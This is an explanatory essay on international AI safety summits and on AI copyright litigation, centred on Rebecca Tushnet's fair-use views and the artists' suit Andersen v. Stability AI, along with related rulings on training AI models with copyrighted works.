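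Others agreed about the change but disagreed about whether it was a loss. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz called the declaration the usual diplomatic drek. He considered the original summit series perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on safety, and declared the series over. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed the end of a program built around "far-fetched risks". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, was closer to Mowshowitz's view and argued that the risks remained but governments had stopped dealing with them together.

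India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The text was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits, which probably made it easier to sign.

The British and American institutes held up better than the diplomacy, though both lost the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The US institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its role in voluntary testing and also began evaluating Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

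Bengio's group published an interim report before the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and a second in February 2026. Time reported that the United States had withheld its support from the second. The 2025 report, written by nearly 100 experts, came closer than anything else produced by the Bletchley process to addressing the open letter's concerns. It covered biological weapons and loss of control, but also bias, job losses, market concentration, and the use of copyrighted work to train models.

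## Rebecca Tushnet on the artists' copyright suit

Artists had already gone to court over whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, a question Biden's order did not settle. The suit Tushnet discussed on the show, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, was the first copyright class action against makers of image generators. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed it in California in January 2023.

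The artists' main target was Stability AI, which in August 2022 had released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written prompts into pictures. According to the artists, Stability paid an organization called LAION to gather more than five billion images from the web, then trained the model on them without permission. The artists also sued DeviantArt, an online art community that had built a generator on Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney, whose generator they believed also used the model.

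The artists said the companies had infringed their copyrights in three ways. Stability had copied their pictures to train the model. The trained model contained "compressed copies" of those pictures, so anyone who distributed it was distributing copies. Every image it produced was a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an older one, like a film adapted from a novel. They also accused the companies of removing copyright information such as signatures, using artists' names to sell products and competing unfairly, and accused DeviantArt of breaking its own terms of service.

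On October 30, 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the artists' claims. He called the complaint "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He let only one infringement claim proceed, Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training. Stability disputed her facts, but a judge has to assume at this stage that the alleged facts are true. Orrick dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims outright because neither had registered their work with the Copyright Office. He gave the artists 30 days to fix and refile almost everything else.

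The companies argued that five billion images could not fit inside a working program, and rough arithmetic supports them. The artists later quoted Stability's chief executive calling the model a two-gigabyte file. Two billion bytes divided among five billion images is 0.4 bytes, or about three bits, per image, and a single pixel of ordinary color takes 24 bits. The model can't hold a copy of every image, though it might hold copies of some, especially those that appear many times in the training data. Orrick told the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies".

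He was more doubtful about the claim that every output was a derivative work. The artists had conceded that no output was likely to be "a close match" for any specific training image, and he was not convinced they could win without showing some similarity.

### Tushnet's position

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Tushnet was a director, quoted two sentences from her appearance on Hard Fork. She said that taking in large amounts of existing work and doing something new with it was "reasonably well established", and that the question was whether there was "something uniquely different about LLMs" that justified treating them differently. LLMs (large language models) produce text, but the same question arises for image generators.

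She had explained her reasoning more fully in September 2023, in a Harvard Gazette interview about novelists' suit against OpenAI. She thought it "pretty clear under current law" that training was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. She treated it as a separate question whether the person who wrote the prompt or the maker of the tool should answer for an output that infringed. In November she told The New Yorker that the precedents were "pretty favorable for the training" and that there was no relevant copyright interest in it if the output didn't infringe, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holly Herndon’s Infinite Art* (2023).

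One of her examples was Google Books, for which Google scanned millions of whole books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use. The precedent helps AI companies because it allowed mass copying for a new purpose. The best candidate for the "uniquely different" feature she was asking about is probably that image generators make pictures people can use instead of hiring an illustrator, whereas Google Books helps people find books.

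### One illustrator's two claims

Suppose an illustrator draws a fox in a yellow raincoat for children's books. She has registered 200 pictures and posted them online. A company downloads them all, trains an image generator on them and millions of others, and sells subscriptions to it.

Downloading makes copies, so the company has to prove fair use as its defense. A judge would weigh four factors, with no formula for combining them.

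1. **The purpose and character of the use.** The company is making money, which helps the illustrator. It will reply that it uses her pictures to find statistical patterns, which is a very different purpose from entertaining children. She can cite the Supreme Court's ruling of May 2023 against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a portrait of Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. The Court stressed that the photograph and the portrait served much the same purpose. Her foxes and the generator's foxes may both end up in children's books.
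2. **The nature of the original work.** Her pictures are creative, not factual, which favors her. This factor seldom decides a case.
3. **The amount copied.** The company took whole pictures. Google copied whole books, though, and still won because its purpose required it and the public saw only extracts.
4. **The effect on the market for the original.** If the generator supplies near-copies of her pictures, that clearly counts against the company. Judges disagree about whether she can also count the fee she might have charged for training, or the work she loses to new pictures that don't copy hers.

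Her claim about outputs needs a separate analysis, in which she has to show that a particular image is substantially similar to the protected parts of her work. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that covers California and other western states, use a two-part test. They first compare specific expressive elements objectively, with experts if necessary, and then ask how an ordinary reasonable observer would see the two works.

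The illustrator will probably lose if a customer types her name and gets an unfamiliar fox on a bicycle, painted in her soft colors and thin lines, because copyright doesn't protect a style. But if the image shows the illustrator's own fox, with the same face and raincoat in nearly the same pose, she will probably win on similarity.

The artist would still have to show that the company was responsible. In *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*, a March 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, Tushnet said this probably depended on how the infringing image was produced. If innocent prompts readily produce such images, the training is to blame and the company's fair use defense is weaker. If a user deliberately works to extract one, it's probably wrong to blame the model.

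### Harm to the artists' market

The artists' best argument is about competition. In an interview published by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, McKernan described losing work to AI and teaching as an adjunct professor to make ends meet. McKernan's students were worried because entry-level jobs were disappearing.

The statute's fourth factor is the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the original work. The artists can argue that this covers more than the sale of copies. A company that copies millions of pictures to build a machine that fills the market with substitutes has reduced the value of the originals, even if no single output infringes. A human illustrator may also learn from other people's pictures and then compete with those people, but can't produce thousands of pictures a day.

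Tushnet rejected this view of harm in the 2026 interview. She said that record players put restaurant musicians out of work but that this didn't make records unfair, and that competition from work that doesn't infringe is good for audiences. In 2023 she had told the Gazette that people worried about lost jobs should look to labor law and unfair competition law.

The record player is an imperfect comparison, since its makers didn't need to copy the restaurant musicians' performances to build it. Her broader point is harder to answer, because if lawful competition counts as harm, copyright begins to protect an illustrator's style and subject matter, which others have always been free to use.

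She also argued that rejecting fair use would move money to Thomson Reuters, Warner and other large rights holders and do little for artists. Publishers and labels might make one-time payments to current authors, but they would write future contracts that paid almost nothing for AI training. She saw artists' lack of market power as a bigger problem than any lack of rights.

This argument fits musicians who have signed their rights away better than freelance illustrators, who often keep their copyrights. Even so, an illustrator's share could be tiny. If Stability paid $100 million for five billion images, that would be two cents per image, and an artist with 200 images would get $4. The artists could reply that some of them want the right to refuse, whatever the price. A court also doesn't have to consider who would end up with the money, so the argument is better suited to Congress.

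### What the courts have done

The artists filed an amended complaint in November 2023, adding seven plaintiffs and a new defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion. Ortiz returned with a copyright claim against Runway. In August 2024, Orrick let all the copyright claims proceed, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) shows. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* (2024) reported that he dismissed several other claims, including the contract claims against DeviantArt.

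| Claim | October 2023 | August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability copied registered works for training | Allowed for Andersen | Allowed |
| Midjourney and DeviantArt infringed copyright | Dismissed, could refile | Allowed |
| Companies are liable for users' infringement | Dismissed, could refile | New version allowed against Stability and Runway |
| Companies removed copyright information | Dismissed, could refile | Dismissed for good |
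| Companies misused artists' names | Dismissed, could refile | New trademark claims allowed against Midjourney |
| DeviantArt broke its terms of service | Dismissed, could refile | Dismissed for good |

The artists had improved their case considerably. They cited academic papers suggesting that Stable Diffusion could closely reproduce some training images, and showed that Midjourney, when given their names, had produced pictures resembling their work. Orrick now accepted that a model might contain a work as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He also let the claims go ahead without requiring an example of an output substantially similar to a registered work, leaving that question to be tested on the evidence.

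The artists' suit survived a stage at which Tushnet's side of the argument had looked strong in 2023. But Orrick has not ruled on fair use, the issue on which Tushnet was most confident. The artists' lawyer, Matthew Butterick, wrote of the decision in *The end of the beginning* that "it only means we get to start".

The case has moved slowly. The court had set a trial for September 2026, according to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reported that Orrick instead granted the artists more time that month and moved the summary judgment hearing to September 29, 2027. At that hearing he could decide fair use without a trial, and he is also due to consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class. Getty Images, a much larger rights holder, is suing Stability in the same court over more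 than 12 million photographs. A different judge let most of that suit proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

Two other judges in the district ruled on fair use in June 2025, both in suits brought by authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. He rejected the argument about competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competitors.

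Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company but rejected that comparison, because a class of schoolchildren is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. According to a summary of the ruling by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be illegal, because it could flood the market and weaken people's incentive to create. Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence of such harm.

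On training, both results supported Tushnet's forecast, but only Alsup shared her view of market harm. Under Chhabria's reasoning, evidence of lost commissions would help the artists, but they would also need to connect the losses to the copying of their work, since a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would compete with illustrators too.

Alsup held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement set no precedent on training. It concerned how Anthropic had acquired the books, which Tushnet had not addressed in her two questions in the Gazette. Meta faces a similar claim over its use of file-sharing networks, with a hearing set for February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v.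 Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

The settlement also complicates her argument about who gets the money. Authors generally have to share the payments with their publishers, but even half of $3,000 is a meaningful sum for many writers. Still, it was a one-time payment for piracy, and Andersen and her colleagues would find it hard to get a similar one because LAION's dataset consisted of links to images on the web, many of which artists had posted themselves, rather than pirated files.

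On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the ruling that least fits Tushnet's forecast. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points. The court held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that the use was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

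ROSS's search engine gave its users passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. ROSS lost even though its outputs weren't infringing, which is hard to reconcile with what Tushnet told The New Yorker. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that the trial judge had gone further and counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used that data to train its own tools. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees. Tushnet likewise warned in 2026 against recognizing such a market, because an owner can always say it would have charged for a use it dislikes, including criticism.

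In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan sees the decision as a warning to companies like Stability. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the judges got the law wrong, partly because copyright shouldn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Madigan's warning seems reasonable but easy to overstate. ROSS's tool created no new expression and served nearly the same purpose as the product it had copied from. The ruling also doesn't bind Orrick, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit.

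The New York Times, which publishes Hard Fork, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles on December 27, 2023, less than eight weeks after the episode. Its complaint included long passages that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word, the sort of evidence about outputs that the artists had lacked. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get them, which raises Tushnet's question about who is responsible for an output.

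A New York court has combined the case with other suits against OpenAI. The final written arguments on summary judgment were due on November 6, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The case was still pending later that month. NPR had reported in August 2023 that the Times was considering a suit, so the publisher's interest in the subject was public before the episode came out. The choice of guest doesn't suggest that this interest shaped the segment, since Tushnet had told the Gazette in September that OpenAI had the stronger argument.
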